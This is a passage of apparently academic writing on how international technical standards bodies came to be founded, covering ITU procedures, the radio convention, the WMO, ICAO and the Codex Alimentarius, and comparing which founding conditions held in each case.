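The standards sector's members hold an assembly every four years to decide which study groups to have and which questions they will work on. Government officials and company engineers send in written proposals. An editor, who often works for a company, combines them into a draft, and the study group revises it until nobody has a serious objection.

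For most technical texts, ITU then publishes the draft for a four-week "last call", when governments and companies can comment. The draft becomes a Recommendation if there are no substantive comments. Otherwise, the group works through them and may hold another review or return to the text at its next meeting. A draft with policy or regulatory consequences, for example on telephone numbering, goes through a slower process. ITU formally consults member states, and at least 70% of those replying must agree that the group may consider approval. A single state can then block the draft by objecting at the meeting.

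A company that joins an ITU sector can propose and draft text, comment on it, and supply the chair of a group, but it cannot vote. This matters less in the technical groups, because they rarely vote and the engineers who write the text have great influence over it. Recommendations gain much of their force when national regulators adopt them, as Völkerrechtsblog notes. However, firms can also take their work to other standard-setters, and many have.

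### Which conditions held in 1865 and 1906

| Founding condition | Telegraph, 1865 | Radio, 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | Strong for every state that sent telegrams abroad | Strong for most states, weak for Britain and Italy while their contracts ran |
| Leading powers inside | Mostly, but Britain joined later | Yes, with exemptions for Britain and a delay for Italy |
| Narrow mandate | Yes, and states kept control over content | In form only, because the main rule weakened one firm's hold on the market |
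| Earlier practice | Very strong: 52 of 63 articles followed older treaties | Strong: the telegraph conventions and the Berne bureau |
| Agreed measures | Yes: word counts, the franc and Morse | Partly: delegates disputed whether different systems could work together |
| Industry backing | Barely tested, because states ran most networks | No: the leading firm stood to lose |
| Outside enforcement | Little, and little needed | Some: governments controlled licences and many of the lines on shore |

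Earlier practice is the only condition that clearly held for both the telegraph union and the radio convention. This fits Keohane's argument that an existing framework makes each new issue easier to handle. The radio convention adopted ten articles directly from the 1875 telegraph convention. The telegraph union was founded in 1865 without Britain, then the leading industrial power, which is some evidence that a body with predecessors doesn't need the strongest state at the start.

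Krasner's account fits radio better. States argued largely in line with their existing contracts and equipment, and Britain, which could have walked out, got exemptions written for it. But Britain could not stop the rule, because ships needed to reach other countries' stations as well as British ones.

The radio case also suggests that industry backing is not always required. The convention took effect without Marconi's support, and within six years the duty to connect covered ships as well as coast stations. Governments could do this because they licensed the stations, owned or controlled many of the lines on shore, and, in Britain's case, could buy the coastal network. Industry's consent would probably matter much more where governments have less control over the firms.

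## How the World Meteorological Organization was founded

Telegraph administrations had a treaty from 1865, but national weather services worked together for more than 70 years without one, through an association of their directors called the International Meteorological Organization. In 1947 the directors drew up a treaty that replaced it with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). *The history of the International Meteorological Organization 1872–1951* (Cannegieter, 1963) is the fullest account of the older body. Cannegieter ran its secretariat for ten years and later sat on its governing committee.

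### The congress of 1873

From about 1850, the telegraph let a central office collect reports from many weather stations on the same day, map them and warn places in a storm's path. *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006) notes that Europe's smaller countries soon wanted one another's reports, because weather moves quickly. By the 1860s, weather services across Europe were exchanging reports through Paris. But they took measurements at different hours and in different units, so their reports were hard to put on one map.

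Meteorologists met in Leipzig in 1872 to compare methods. They wanted an official body to adopt common rules, so the Austrian government invited other governments to send the directors of their weather services to Vienna in September 1873. WMO's *19th Century Origins* quotes the Dutch director Christophorus Buys Ballot, who chaired the congress, calling for a worldwide network, free exchange of observations, and agreed methods and units. WMO acknowledges that some sources put the beginning earlier, at an 1853 conference in Brussels, where seafaring nations agreed on a common weather log for ships.

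The Vienna congress agreed on symbols for rain, snow and similar events, and left a small committee to see that the weather services carried out its decisions. In 1874 the committee drafted a telegraph code in groups of five digits. In the first group, the first three digits gave the air pressure in tenths of a millimetre, without the hundreds digit, and the last two gave the wind direction on a scale where 24 meant west. A station with a pressure of 762.4 mm and a west wind sent 62424, which a forecaster in any country could read. British stations used similar groups but still reported pressure in inches and temperature in degrees Fahrenheit.

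Observing times were also only partly settled. The committee recommended readings as close as possible to 7, 13 and 21 hours local time, so a 7 o'clock reading in Lisbon came more than an hour and a half after one in Vienna. No instrument could classify clouds, so the directors produced an atlas, first shown in 1896, with pictures of the agreed cloud forms.

### Resolutions that bound nobody

The organization soon lost its official character. When its committee tried to call another official congress in the 1880s, more than one government refused to take part, though none objected to private talks between the heads of the weather services. The committee dissolved itself. The heads of the services then met privately in Munich in 1891, and the organisers turned down the Bavarian authorities' offer of an official opening. From then on, the organization's resolutions were only recommendations.

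The directors had little power to enforce the organization's rules or to get other international bodies to cooperate. In the 1930s, India changed the organization's code for ship reports, mainly to save money, and the organization's maritime commission sent a severe protest by telegram. When the governing committee met in 1933, the Indian director explained his reasons, and the committee passed a milder resolution disapproving of such changes. In 1896, the directors had asked for faster handling of weather telegrams, but the international telegraph conference at Budapest said it could not help.

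Money was scarce as well. The directors rejected a permanent bureau in 1894 as unrealistic, and did not agree to set up even a small secretariat until 1926. Edwards reports that its budget never exceeded $20,000 a year. He also describes a scheme to collect monthly averages from about 500 stations around the world. Its data for 1911 were published in 1917, and later volumes were up to 13 years late. Slow mail and unsettled standards caused much of the delay, but the directors also had no government commitments they could use to press for the data.

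### Why services shared their observations anyway

National weather services kept exchanging reports without any legal duty to do so because each received far more than it gave. Suppose ten neighbouring countries each run 20 stations, at a cost of 1 per station. Each home station's reports are worth 3 to a country's forecasters, and each foreign station's are worth 0.5. Without exchange, each country gets 60 in value from its stations and spends 20, for a net gain of 40. If all ten exchange reports, each also receives reports from 180 foreign stations, worth 90, and spends, say, 2 on telegrams to send its own, for a net gain of 128. All ten services can use the same report, so each country sends reports from 20 stations and receives them from 180.

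A country that stopped sending weather observations would save only 2 (C). Other countries' weather services would notice the gap on their maps the same day, so the probability of detection (p) is close to 1. If they stopped sending observations in return, the country would lose 90 (L). The exchange therefore meets the compliance condition, C < p × L, without inspectors.

A station on a remote island, by contrast, creates a cooperation problem. Suppose it costs 5 a year and is worth 1 to each of the ten countries. Together they gain 10 for a cost of 5, but the country that owns the island would pay 5 and gain 1, so it will not build the station unless others share the cost. Each of the others would rather let someone else pay.

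Daily exchange of weather reports within Europe grew steadily, but Buys Ballot's proposal for an international fund to build observatories on islands and in distant places failed. In 1880 the organization's committee called for telegraph links to Iceland, the Faroes and the Azores, because reports from there would improve European forecasts. According to Cannegieter, it waited nearly a quarter of a century for the links.

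### The argument over official status

Some directors concluded that only governments could supply the money and the commitments. Others, according to Edwards, thought of themselves mainly as scientists and feared that official status would turn them into government representatives, reduce their independence and bring political agendas into their meetings. Even Theodor Hesselberg, the organization's Norwegian president, who supported a treaty, warned in 1939 that official delegates might push aside the experts despite usually knowing less about the science.

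Aviation did the most to weaken the case for keeping the directors' organisation private. The 1919 air treaty set its own rules for exchanging weather data, and governments officially recognised only the air commission that the treaty created. Mostly the same meteorologists sat on both bodies, and by 1933 the air commission had adopted the directors' codes. This gave the codes legal force, but only through the air treaty and only among its members.

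In 1935 Italy proposed that governments appoint the members of all the directors' commissions. The organization's president replied that it covered the weather services of 73 states, while only 30 governments belonged to the air commission. As a compromise, the directors agreed that governments would appoint the members of a new commission on aviation weather, while the other commissions would remain open to experts chosen for their knowledge.

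Edwards adds that by the 1930s, meteorologists had come to understand weather as a process spanning the whole hemisphere, so distant reports were directly useful for national forecasts. Teleprinters and shortwave radio could deliver these reports in time, but the reports came in so many codes that a 1945 handbook did not include a full survey of them.

The directors wrote to governments in 1929 to ask for official status. Their letter arrived on the eve of the Great Depression, and most governments ignored it. In 1939, a meeting in Berlin produced a draft treaty over serious objections from older members and the United States. The directors planned to approve a final version in Washington in 1941, but war broke out two months after the Berlin meeting.

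### Why the change came in 1947

By 1946 it had become more urgent for the directors to decide whether their association should stay private or be set up by governments. Many of its experts had died or left the field, so it had to rebuild its commissions anyway. Transatlantic flights had become routine, and some people suggested leaving the official side of aviation weather to the provisional international aviation body that already existed. The new United Nations offered specialized agency status only to organizations that governments had set up by agreement. If the association stayed private, the directors risked losing influence over aviation, their most demanding user. They already had a draft convention from 1939 to work from, so the post-war wave of treaty-making sped up a change that was already under way.

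The Washington conference opened on 22 September 1947 with a draft from the year before and rival texts from Canada, Britain, the United States and France. Delegates argued longest about membership. The new text divided members into sovereign states and "associate members", the weather services of colonies and other territories, a status many delegates saw as second-class. Francis Reichelderfer, the head of the US Weather Bureau, then argued strongly for a treaty and a link with the UN, though the United States had objected to the Berlin draft eight years earlier. Sir Nelson Johnson, the British president, asked the delegates whether they wanted to drop the treaty, and they voted to continue.

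The delegates solved the membership problem by calling everyone a member and reserving certain votes for states. The conference adopted the convention by 31 votes to none on 11 October. The Soviet Union abstained because it wanted only UN members on the executive committee and disliked the membership rules.

### What the convention required

The original text, in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Convention of the World Meteorological Organization* (1947), lets the congress, in which every member has a vote, adopt technical regulations by a two-thirds majority. Article 8 says that members "shall do their utmost" to implement its decisions. A member that finds a technical requirement impracticable must tell the secretary-general why, and whether its inability to comply is temporary or final. This procedure resembles ICAO's system of notified differences. The convention gives WMO no means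 of punishing a member that departs from the regulations, as long as the member gives its reasons.

The drafters addressed the fears of weather service directors by keeping the directors in charge. Under the convention, only these directors should hold the main offices, and each member's chief delegate should be the director of its weather service. Officers are to regard themselves as representing the organization, not their own countries.

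A territory with its own weather service could join through the state responsible for its foreign relations. It could vote on technical matters, but only states could vote on amending the convention, on membership, on relations with the UN, or in elections for president. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag van de Wereld Meteorologische Organisatie* (1951), the Dutch treaty record, lists 11 French territories and six British territories or groups of territories as separate members. France therefore had 12 votes on technical questions and Britain had seven, both more than the six that the 1906 radio convention had allowed any government. When the directors' association dissolved itself in March 1951, WMO had 44 states and 20 territories as members.

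The convention also provided for the link with the UN that followed in 1951, and it required two-thirds of the member states to approve the terms.

The treaty's most obvious early effect was a larger budget. Edwards puts WMO's spending at about $300,000 a year in the early 1950s, at least 15 times the old secretariat's budget. The effect on compliance is harder to see. Weather services generally adopted a new worldwide reporting code on 1 January 1949, more than a year before the convention took effect, so the voluntary association achieved that reform without legal force. After 1950 the Soviet Union and some other countries kept observing every two hours, although most members thought every three hours was enough. In 1955 the congress divided WMO's rules into "standard" practices, which it expected members to follow, and "recommended" ones, but departures from the standard practices remained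 common for years.

### Who was kept out

In December 1946, the UN General Assembly called for Franco's government to be barred from UN agencies. The Washington conference therefore suspended the Spanish director's rights, and most signatories agreed in a separate protocol that Spain could join once the UN resolution lapsed. *World Meteorological Organization* (1948), a short note in an academic journal, reported the suspension. Spain joined in February 1951.

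In 1946 the directors had already excluded their colleagues from the defeated countries, on the grounds that they were not independent under occupation. The convention then made sovereignty a test for membership. According to Edwards, American legal experts had advised that only states the UN recognised as sovereign should be full members. This rule kept out Germany and, after 1949, the People's Republic of China, since a representative of the earlier Chinese government had signed the convention. The historian Clark Miller, quoted by Edwards, argued that replacing "countries" with "states" imposed a geopolitical map on what had been a geographical one.

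Edwards also counts colonies and individual Soviet republics among those excluded from full membership, though colonies could join with limited votes, and Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own UN seats, joined in April 1948. The Soviet Union joined the same month, more than a year before the United States ratified.

Excluding countries was awkward for WMO because its members benefit from one another's data, and a country that voted to shut out a neighbour might lose that neighbour's weather reports. The first congress, in 1951, invited the People's Republic of China to take part as an observer, and WMO later extended this offer to all non-members.

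### An organisation without an industry

The WMO Convention gives companies no seat, and no large company was asking for one. National weather services, nearly all of them state offices, ran the stations, owned the data and issued the forecasts. Airlines and shipping companies used the forecasts and had good reason to want common codes, but they did not control the observations. WMO's founders therefore did not have to persuade a company like Marconi to share. Some private money helped, such as the 150,000 francs a Spanish foundation gave for a new cloud atlas in the early 1930s. Firms selling weather data, and disputes over which data should remain free, became important only later.

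### Which conditions held in 1873 and 1947

| Founding condition | Vienna, 1873 | Washington, 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | Strong for exchanging reports, weak for paying for remote stations | Stronger, because forecasts now used data from the whole hemisphere |
| Leading powers inside | Yes: the main European services and the United States | Mostly: the United States, Britain and soon the Soviet Union, but not Germany |
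| Narrow mandate | Yes | Yes for the tasks, but membership became political |
| Earlier practice | Some: ships' logs and telegraph exchange | Very strong: 74 years of common work |
| Agreed measures | Partly: shared codes, but different units and hours | Largely, though delegates still argued over codes |
| Industry backing | Untested, because states ran the services | Untested, for the same reason |
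| Outside enforcement | None | Little, mainly through aviation rules |

The clearest conditions for founding the WMO in 1947 were that countries stood to gain from joining and already had practice in working together, much as with the telegraph in 1865. Shared standards were more a result of cooperation than a condition for starting it, since the directors of national weather services had spent decades creating the codes, observation hours and cloud types already in use when the treaty was signed.

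The history only partly supports Mitrany. Specialists kept the exchange going for decades with little help from governments, but they did not find technical questions easy. In 1947 they agreed on the new weather code only two days before their meetings ended. Membership became a political issue as soon as governments became the members, as the sceptical directors had feared.

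## How the International Civil Aviation Organization was founded

Aviation had an official body decades before the weather services did. The air treaty of 1919 created the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), which from 1922 could change technical rules for all its members by a vote, without approval from national parliaments. ICAO replaced it in 1947. States can depart from ICAO's rules if they give notice, which makes it weaker than ICAN in that respect, but it gained the members that ICAN had failed to attract.

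### The commission of 1919

Nineteen European states tried to draft an air convention in 1910 but could not agree on a text. The Paris peace conference took up the task again in 1919, when aircraft had improved greatly but hardly anyone had experience carrying passengers or cargo. *The Regulatory Functions of ICAN and ICAO* (Erler, 1964) is the fullest comparison of how the two bodies made their rules.

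The Paris convention had 43 articles and eight annexes. Seven annexes were technical, on subjects such as airworthiness certificates, pilots' licences and traffic rules, and the eighth dealt with customs. Every member had to ratify a change to an article, but ICAN could change a technical annex with three-quarters of its votes, and the change bound all members as soon as ICAN notified them. A French delegate called this a great innovation in international lawmaking.

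ICAN could amend its existing technical annexes much faster than the articles of its convention, which needed ratification. Members unanimously approved amendments to the articles in 1922 and 1923, but the last ratification came only in December 1926. Bolivia, under diplomatic pressure to ratify, left the convention instead. The 1929 amendments took until 1933, and those of 1935 never took effect. One of the 1935 amendments would have added an annex on radio, because ICAN believed that adding a new annex required a treaty change. It issued the radio rules as recommendations, and states wrote them into their own laws.

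The great powers accepted majority voting because they expected to control the majority. The original text gave Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States enough votes to outnumber everyone else. If all five had joined with 17 other states, each of the five would have had four votes, giving them 20 votes against 17. States that had been neutral in the war refused to join on these terms. Under the compromise of 1923, set out in the UK Foreign Office's *Protocol Amending Article 34 of the Convention* (1925), each state got one vote, but a change to an annex needed three-quarters of all possible votes, including those of at least three of the five powers.

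Under this voting rule, an absent state in effect counted as a vote against. In six of ICAN's first 23 sessions, so few states attended that a rule could pass only if everyone present agreed. The members later lowered the threshold to three-quarters of those present, provided that this came to two-thirds of the whole membership.

The convention also tried to put pressure on outsiders. Article 5 forbade members to let aircraft from non-member states fly over their territory without a special and temporary permit. Switzerland objected at once, because it wanted lasting agreements with neighbours such as Germany, which the victors had practically excluded. Six other neutral states joined the protest. ICAN first allowed individual exceptions, which every member had to accept, and then amended the article to let members make their own agreements with outsiders. Denmark and Sweden joined in 1927,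 soon after the amendment took effect, and the Netherlands followed in 1928. A ban on outsiders can harm members whose main partners are outside, and this one kept away states that might otherwise have joined.

### The powers that stayed outside

Germany, China, the Soviet Union and the United States never joined ICAN. The American absence is the most surprising because an American general had proposed majority voting. The United States signed the convention with reservations, and the president sent it to the Senate on 16 June 1926, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (MacCracken)*, an instruction for a 1929 meeting. The United States never ratified it.

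Many legal writers say the United States stayed out of the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN) because the American constitution did not let the Senate hand its treaty power to a foreign commission. Erler argues that the reasons were purely political. The American reservations concerned customs and ICAN's link with the League of Nations, which isolationist senators detested, not ICAN's power over technical rules. This argument is fairly convincing, but American officials also said in 1929 that they could not accept a wider power to make binding rules, so a dislike of such rules probably played some part.

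Instead, the United States helped create a separate convention for the Americas, which states signed at Havana in 1928. The Havana convention had no permanent commission. A conference in 1937 proposed one, but governments never set it up. Spain had launched another rival, an Ibero-American convention, in 1926, but it failed.

Non-members copied much of ICAN's work. The American aviation law of 1938 and the regulations under it, for example, closely followed the Paris convention and its annexes. Coordination theory predicts this, since a country whose pilots will fly abroad gains by using the same signals and procedures as other countries, even if it has not joined the convention.

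The International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN) had 33 member states in 1944 and was ready to resume normal work after the war. Its members would have preferred to extend it, but the United States refused to join and proposed a new organisation instead. By Erler's account, the United States refused mainly because joining would have meant reversing its earlier position and losing prestige, not because it considered ICAN outdated.

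### Four plans for the air

Representatives of 54 nations met in Chicago from 1 November to 7 December 1944, according to ICAO's account of the conference. The United States issued the invitations and left out the enemy states. The Soviet Union refused at the last minute to attend because it objected to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and it did not join ICAO until 1970.

The delegates considered four drafts. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body own and operate the airlines on the world's main routes. New Zealand's delegate argued that if governments could trust an organisation to prevent war, they could trust one to run an airline. A committee rejected the idea early on. It survives only in Article 55 of the Chicago Convention, which lets ICAO's Council study international ownership.

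The other three drafts all included a permanent international body, and they differed mainly over how much of the airline business it would control.

| Draft | Power over technical rules | Power over routes, flights and fares |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An assembly adopts minimum standards, which take effect unless most states disapprove | Advice only |
| Canada | An assembly amends the annexes by two-thirds of all possible votes, and most changes bind every member | Allocates routes, reviews fares and sets the number of flights, under fixed formulas |
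| Britain | The body administers safety standards and sets minimum requirements for airports | Much the same as Canada's, with more discretion |

These positions closely followed national interests. Britain had concentrated on building fighters and bombers during the war, so the United States had most of the transport aircraft and expected to do well in an open market. Britain feared American domination and wanted a regulator to share out the traffic. But it had a strong bargaining position, because many of the places where long-distance flights needed to land were in the British Empire and Commonwealth.

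### The fifth freedom

The dispute came to centre on rights that the delegates called freedoms of the air. For an American airline that flies from New York to Rome by way of Ireland and Paris, the first freedom is the right to cross a country without landing, and the second is the right to land in Ireland to refuel. The third lets it carry passengers from New York to Rome, and the fourth lets it carry passengers from Rome to New York. The fifth lets it sell seats from Paris to Rome.

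The fifth freedom could decide whether a long route made money. Suppose a 40-seat aircraft must fill 26 seats to cover its costs and leaves New York full. If 20 passengers get off in Paris and the airline cannot replace them, it flies on to Rome at a loss. With the fifth freedom, it can fill the empty seats in Paris, but a French or Italian airline might otherwise have carried those passengers.

When open committee meetings made no progress, the American, British and Canadian delegations met privately and almost continuously from 12 to 20 November. They produced a partial joint draft, to which none of them was committed. Under the draft, the new body would not allocate routes, and regional associations of airlines would set fares. The body's board could recommend changes to the fares. If the airlines ignored its recommendations, the board could set fares itself unless a state concerned objected.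 The draft left open who would decide the number of flights.

Britain and the United States agreed that fifth-freedom traffic needed some limit so that local airlines could compete, but not on a formula. President Roosevelt appealed to Churchill on 21 November and then again, warning that Congress might be less generous with wartime aid if the talks failed. Churchill told his delegation to finish only the technical arrangements.

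The United States then proposed putting the freedoms into separate, optional agreements. By June 1947, 36 states had accepted the first two freedoms. The agreement on all five never had more than 17 parties, and the United States itself gave notice in July 1946 that it was leaving.

Under Article 6 of the Convention, a scheduled international air service needs permission from every state it flies over or into. States therefore had to negotiate routes in pairs, and the conference gave them a standard form of agreement to use.

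Britain and the United States signed the most important of these deals in Bermuda in February 1946. Airlines would agree fares among themselves, subject to approval by both governments. As the Americans wanted, neither government would fix the number of flights in advance. Airlines could carry fifth-freedom traffic but had to plan their capacity mainly around traffic to and from their own countries, and either government could ask for a review later. Many other pairs of countries copied these terms. The two governments had privately reached a compromise that more than 50 had failed to reach in Chicago, though they also had another year of experience and a strong interest in starting flights.

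### What the conference achieved

While the main committee argued, ten technical subcommittees wrote 188 pages of draft rules on subjects such as airworthiness, air traffic control, maps and accident investigation. They had ICAN's annexes and five years of wartime flying to draw on. An Australian delegate said that the technical problems of air transport were "largely solved" and that the remaining ones were political.

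This contrast is good evidence for Mitrany's view that specialists can agree on technical rules if governments confine them to that task. But ICAO got its narrow mandate because broader plans failed, not because the delegates set out to separate the two subjects. Britain and Canada had wanted one body with both kinds of power. ICAO ranks the conference among the most successful ever held, but Roosevelt, who had wanted a general exchange of traffic rights, reportedly died thinking it had failed.

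The Convention gave every state one vote in an Assembly but gave most of the work to a permanent Council of 21 states. Its original text, archived by UNHCR, requires the Assembly to give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, those that contribute most to facilities for air navigation, and states from regions that would otherwise be unrepresented. The great powers could therefore expect seats without the weighted votes that had caused much trouble in 1919. The first election, for the provisional Council, nearly went wrong when India failed to win a seat. Norway offered India its own, and Cuba then gave up its seat so that Norway could stay.

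Members also had to leave the Paris and Havana conventions. Former enemies could join only if four-fifths of the Assembly agreed and every state they had attacked in the war consented.

### A provisional body

The Convention needed 26 ratifications, which the delegates thought might take three years, so they also signed an interim agreement that created a provisional organisation, PICAO. Under the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (copy at Lawphil, an online law library), PICAO would last until the Convention took effect, but no longer than three years.

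The Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) could only advise. This allowed the American government to treat the interim agreement as an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate, although critics disputed that it qualified as one. The interim agreement took effect on 6 June 1945, and PICAO began work on 15 August, less than nine months after the Chicago conference ended. The permanent Convention took effect on 4 April 1947.

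PICAO spent much of the interim revising the draft annexes. It also worked on how to pay for remote weather stations, a problem the weather directors had failed to solve. In September 1946 governments agreed through PICAO to share the work of keeping weather ships at 13 points in the North Atlantic. Airlines crossing the ocean needed the ships' reports, and each station served all of them. The Convention has a permanent procedure for similar cases. If a state asks for help with an airport, a radio station or a weather service, the Council can pay for it and divide the capital cost among consenting states whose airlines use it.

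### How a Standard becomes a rule

ICAO's rule-making follows the Convention closely in its later stages and more loosely at the start.

| Stage | Convention of 1944 | Practice today |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The Air Navigation Commission sets up technical subcommissions, which any state may join (Article 57) | Smaller panels of experts, whom states and international organisations nominate |
| Review | Twelve experts in aeronautics recommend changes to the Council (Articles 56 and 57) | Nineteen experts, who first send drafts to states and organisations for comment |
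| Adoption | Two-thirds of the Council, at a special meeting (Article 90) | 24 of 36 Council members |
| Disapproval | A majority of all member states can stop the rule within three months, or longer if the Council allows (Article 90) | 97 of 193 states |
| Notice of differences | Immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has amended a Standard (Article 38) | The same duty |

Panels do the drafting that the Convention assigned to subcommissions, although the Convention does not mention panels. The Council appoints the members of the Air Navigation Commission from people nominated by states, based on their experience in aeronautics. The Commission can recommend rules but cannot adopt them.

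Governments that do not respond at the disapproval stage are counted as consenting. Twenty-four governments can now adopt a rule that takes effect unless 97 object, so a government that has not studied the text does not delay it. The Convention also made it much easier to cover new subjects. Article 37 lists eleven, from airport design to customs, and also allows rules on any other matter that concerns the safety, regularity or efficiency of air navigation. ICAO has used this power to expand from 12 draft annexes to 19 annexes without having to change the treaty, a requirement that had delayed ICAN's radio rules.

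When a state reports that its rules differ from a Standard, the Council must tell every other state. Suppose a Standard requires pilots to have a medical examination every 12 months, and one state requires it only every 24. The state keeps its rule and reports the difference, but Article 39 requires it to write on each affected licence how it falls short of the Standard. Under Article 40, a pilot with such a licence may fly abroad only with the permission of each state whose territory the flight enters.

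In return, Article 33 requires every member to recognise another state's certificates if that state's requirements for aircraft and crew are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, 50 states would need 1,225 bilateral agreements to accept one another's certificates. The drafters also gave manufacturers and pilots time to adjust. A new airworthiness Standard does not apply to aircraft types whose makers submitted the prototype for certification within three years of the Standard's adoption. Pilots who already held licences when ICAO first set a Standard had up to five years to meet it.

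### Binding rules or advice?

ICAN's technical rules bound its members, although some allowed exceptions. ICAO's rules are much less binding. At the Chicago conference, the Canadian draft largely kept ICAN's system, but the American draft favoured a body with less power, and the technical committee thought that on many subjects states would accept only recommendations. The committee also ran out of time to finish the twelve annexes, so the conference could only accept them for further study, and they did not become part of the treaty itself. Under Article 54 they are called annexes "for convenience".

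Erler concludes that ICAO's regulations are legally only recommendations, though states have a duty to apply them in good faith and break the Convention if they don't notify ICAO of a difference from a Standard. Some lawyers argue that the rules are binding, but states have a great deal of freedom either way. In 1949 the American government could treat almost any unwelcome rule as impracticable under its own criteria. A rule qualified if it harmed the national interest, required new legislation, lacked funding, caused aviation substantial hardship or was less safe than existing American practice.

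One exception is the high seas, where no state controls the airspace. Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air binding there, and no state can opt out.

ICAO has little power to punish a state that ignores a Standard. The Council must report infractions to the members and, if the state does nothing, to the Assembly. If states take a dispute to the Council, a state that defies the final decision loses its votes, and members must close their airspace to any airline that defies it. Other methods, such as ICAO's audits and national blacklists of unsafe airlines, came decades later.

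This history fits well with the trade-off Cihon and colleagues describe between broad membership and strict rules. ICAN had stricter rules and lacked several leading powers, while ICAO relaxed the rules and eventually attracted nearly every country. But two cases can't establish that the rules caused the difference in membership. The United States had other reasons to avoid ICAN, and by 1944 it could no longer expect aviation to remain divided between the two sides of the Atlantic.

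### The airlines' own body

The Convention keeps airlines out of ICAO's governing bodies. No state's representative on the Council may have an active role or a financial interest in an international airline. But each state must ensure that its international airlines report their traffic, costs and income to the Council.

In April 1945, four months after the Chicago conference, 57 airlines from 31 countries founded their own body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), in Havana. It succeeded an association that European airlines had created in 1919. The failure in Chicago left fares without an international regulator, and IATA took on much the same role that the joint draft had planned for regional associations. Airlines met in regional conferences, where each airline had one vote. A fare needed unanimous agreement and then the approval of the governments concerned. The Bermuda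 agreement gave this system official support.

The arrangement helped passengers cross several networks on a single ticket, because airlines that charged agreed fares could easily accept one another's tickets. But it also prevented airlines from competing on price. Governments tolerated what was in effect a cartel partly because many of them owned the airlines.

The airlines had a less direct role in setting safety rules. IATA and other international organisations, such as the pilots' federation, can nominate experts to ICAO's panels and comment on drafts, but only governments vote. As in the ITU, firms influence the text through their engineers. The leading airlines had much more to gain from common rules than Marconi had in 1906, because an airline whose crews must follow different procedures in every country has higher costs and more accidents. They fought over who could fly where. Pan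 American, the dominant American airline, wanted foreign landing rights without giving any in return.

### Which conditions held in 1919 and 1944

| Founding condition | Paris, 1919 | Chicago, 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | Strong in Europe, weaker for the United States before regular ocean flights | Strong for every state that wanted international flights |
| Leading powers inside | No: the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union stayed outside | Mostly: the United States and Britain, but not the Soviet Union, Germany or Japan |
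| Narrow mandate | Mostly, but with a ban on outsiders' aircraft | Yes, because wider plans failed |
| Earlier practice | Little: one failed draft and wartime flying | Very strong: ICAN's annexes and 22 years of work |
| Agreed measures | Partly, because civil aviation was so new | Largely, though the annexes were still drafts |
| Industry backing | Barely tested, because there were few airlines | Strong for technical rules, divided over routes |
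| Outside enforcement | Some, but it drove neutral states away | Strong: each state could refuse aircraft and crews below the Standards |

ICAO's founding is the first of these in which outside enforcement was strong from the start. States already controlled their own airspace and airports, and the Chicago Convention made this control a reason for other states to meet the Standards. A state whose airline cannot land abroad loses far more than it saves on inspections, so L in the compliance condition is large. The chance of being caught, p, was less certain because the Convention did not provide for ICAO inspectors.

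Keohane's argument that a body with a predecessor needs less support from a dominant power fits this case poorly. ICAN had a working staff, tested rules and 33 members, but the strongest aviation power still insisted on replacing it. ICAN's practices carried over into the new annexes, but the organisation did not survive.

The Soviet Union's absence did much less damage than would be expected from the theory of cooperation problems. A Soviet airline flying to Paris or London needed permission to enter and had to follow the local rules, whether or not its government had signed the Convention.

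## How the Codex Alimentarius Commission was founded

In the 1950s, countries had no common food standards, so each judged imports by its own law and could turn back cargo that failed. Randell's *Codex Alimentarius*, a history of the commission's origins, traces the problem to the second half of the nineteenth century, when governments passed the first general laws against adulterated food. Some governments let the official chemist decide what counted as adulterated, while others set rules for particular foods, so exporters had to meet different requirements in different countries.

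Differences between national food laws became harder to ignore as manufacturers used new chemicals to preserve and colour food and farmers sprayed crops with new pesticides. In 1950 a joint committee of FAO and WHO nutrition experts complained that food laws often contradicted one another and that governments passed new ones without a scientific basis. In 1955 the two organisations set up a permanent expert committee on additives.

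Trade could stop because a country had no rule for a substance, just as it could because a rule was strict. According to GAO's *International Food Safety* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the United States seized European wine in 1990 because it contained traces of procymidone, a fungicide. American regulators had never set a limit for procymidone, so any amount was illegal. Exporters and importers said the ban could cost them up to $300 million in sales.

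### The Austrian code and the dairy code

Between 1897 and 1911, experts from Austro-Hungarian universities and food companies compiled descriptions of what ordinary foods should contain. Their Codex Alimentarius Austriacus had no legal force, but courts used it to decide whether a product was what the seller claimed. In the 1950s Hans Frenzel, a former Austrian food minister, campaigned for a European version, and in June 1958 a council began work on it. The council never settled many of the disputes over individual standards. Because it was short of money, it had governments host and pay for its committees, an arrangement the later commission copied.

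The dairy industry had got further. The International Dairy Federation, founded in 1903, wrote its own standards for milk products, then asked FAO to take over because it wanted an intergovernmental body to do the work. This was nearly the opposite of Marconi's position in 1906. Dairy exporters gained from a rule that every customs office would apply, and only governments could provide one. A joint FAO/WHO committee of government experts began meeting in 1958. It consulted governments between meetings, and Codex based its own procedure on this method.

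By 1960 several other bodies were writing food standards, including the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which covered fresh fruit and vegetables. Governments risked ending up with international standards that conflicted with one another, as their national rules already did.

### The decisions of 1960 to 1963

In August 1960 the European council asked to associate itself with WHO, which passed the matter to FAO. That October, FAO's regional conference for Europe called for agreement on minimum food standards, and according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *History*, it wanted that agreement to be international rather than regional. FAO's director-general, B.R. Sen, then negotiated with WHO and the European bodies, and the council agreed in June 1961 to hand over its work.

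The FAO Conference, where all FAO members vote, created the commission in November 1961. It acted under Article VI of FAO's constitution, which lets it set up commissions open to every member (FAO, 1961). The World Health Assembly approved the joint programme in May 1963, and the commission met in Rome on 25 June. About 120 participants from 30 countries and 16 international organisations attended, and J.L. Harvey, an American, chaired the meeting (Codex Alimentarius Commission, *Participants and Officers of the Commission*, 1963).

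The founders had no treaty to ratify, so they needed only 19 months to get from the resolution to the first session, while the WMO Convention took about two and a half years to come into force. A joint programme also meant that FAO, which dealt with farming and trade, and WHO, which dealt with health, did not have to compete for control of the subject. But without a treaty, the commission could not oblige anyone to follow its standards or to pay for them.

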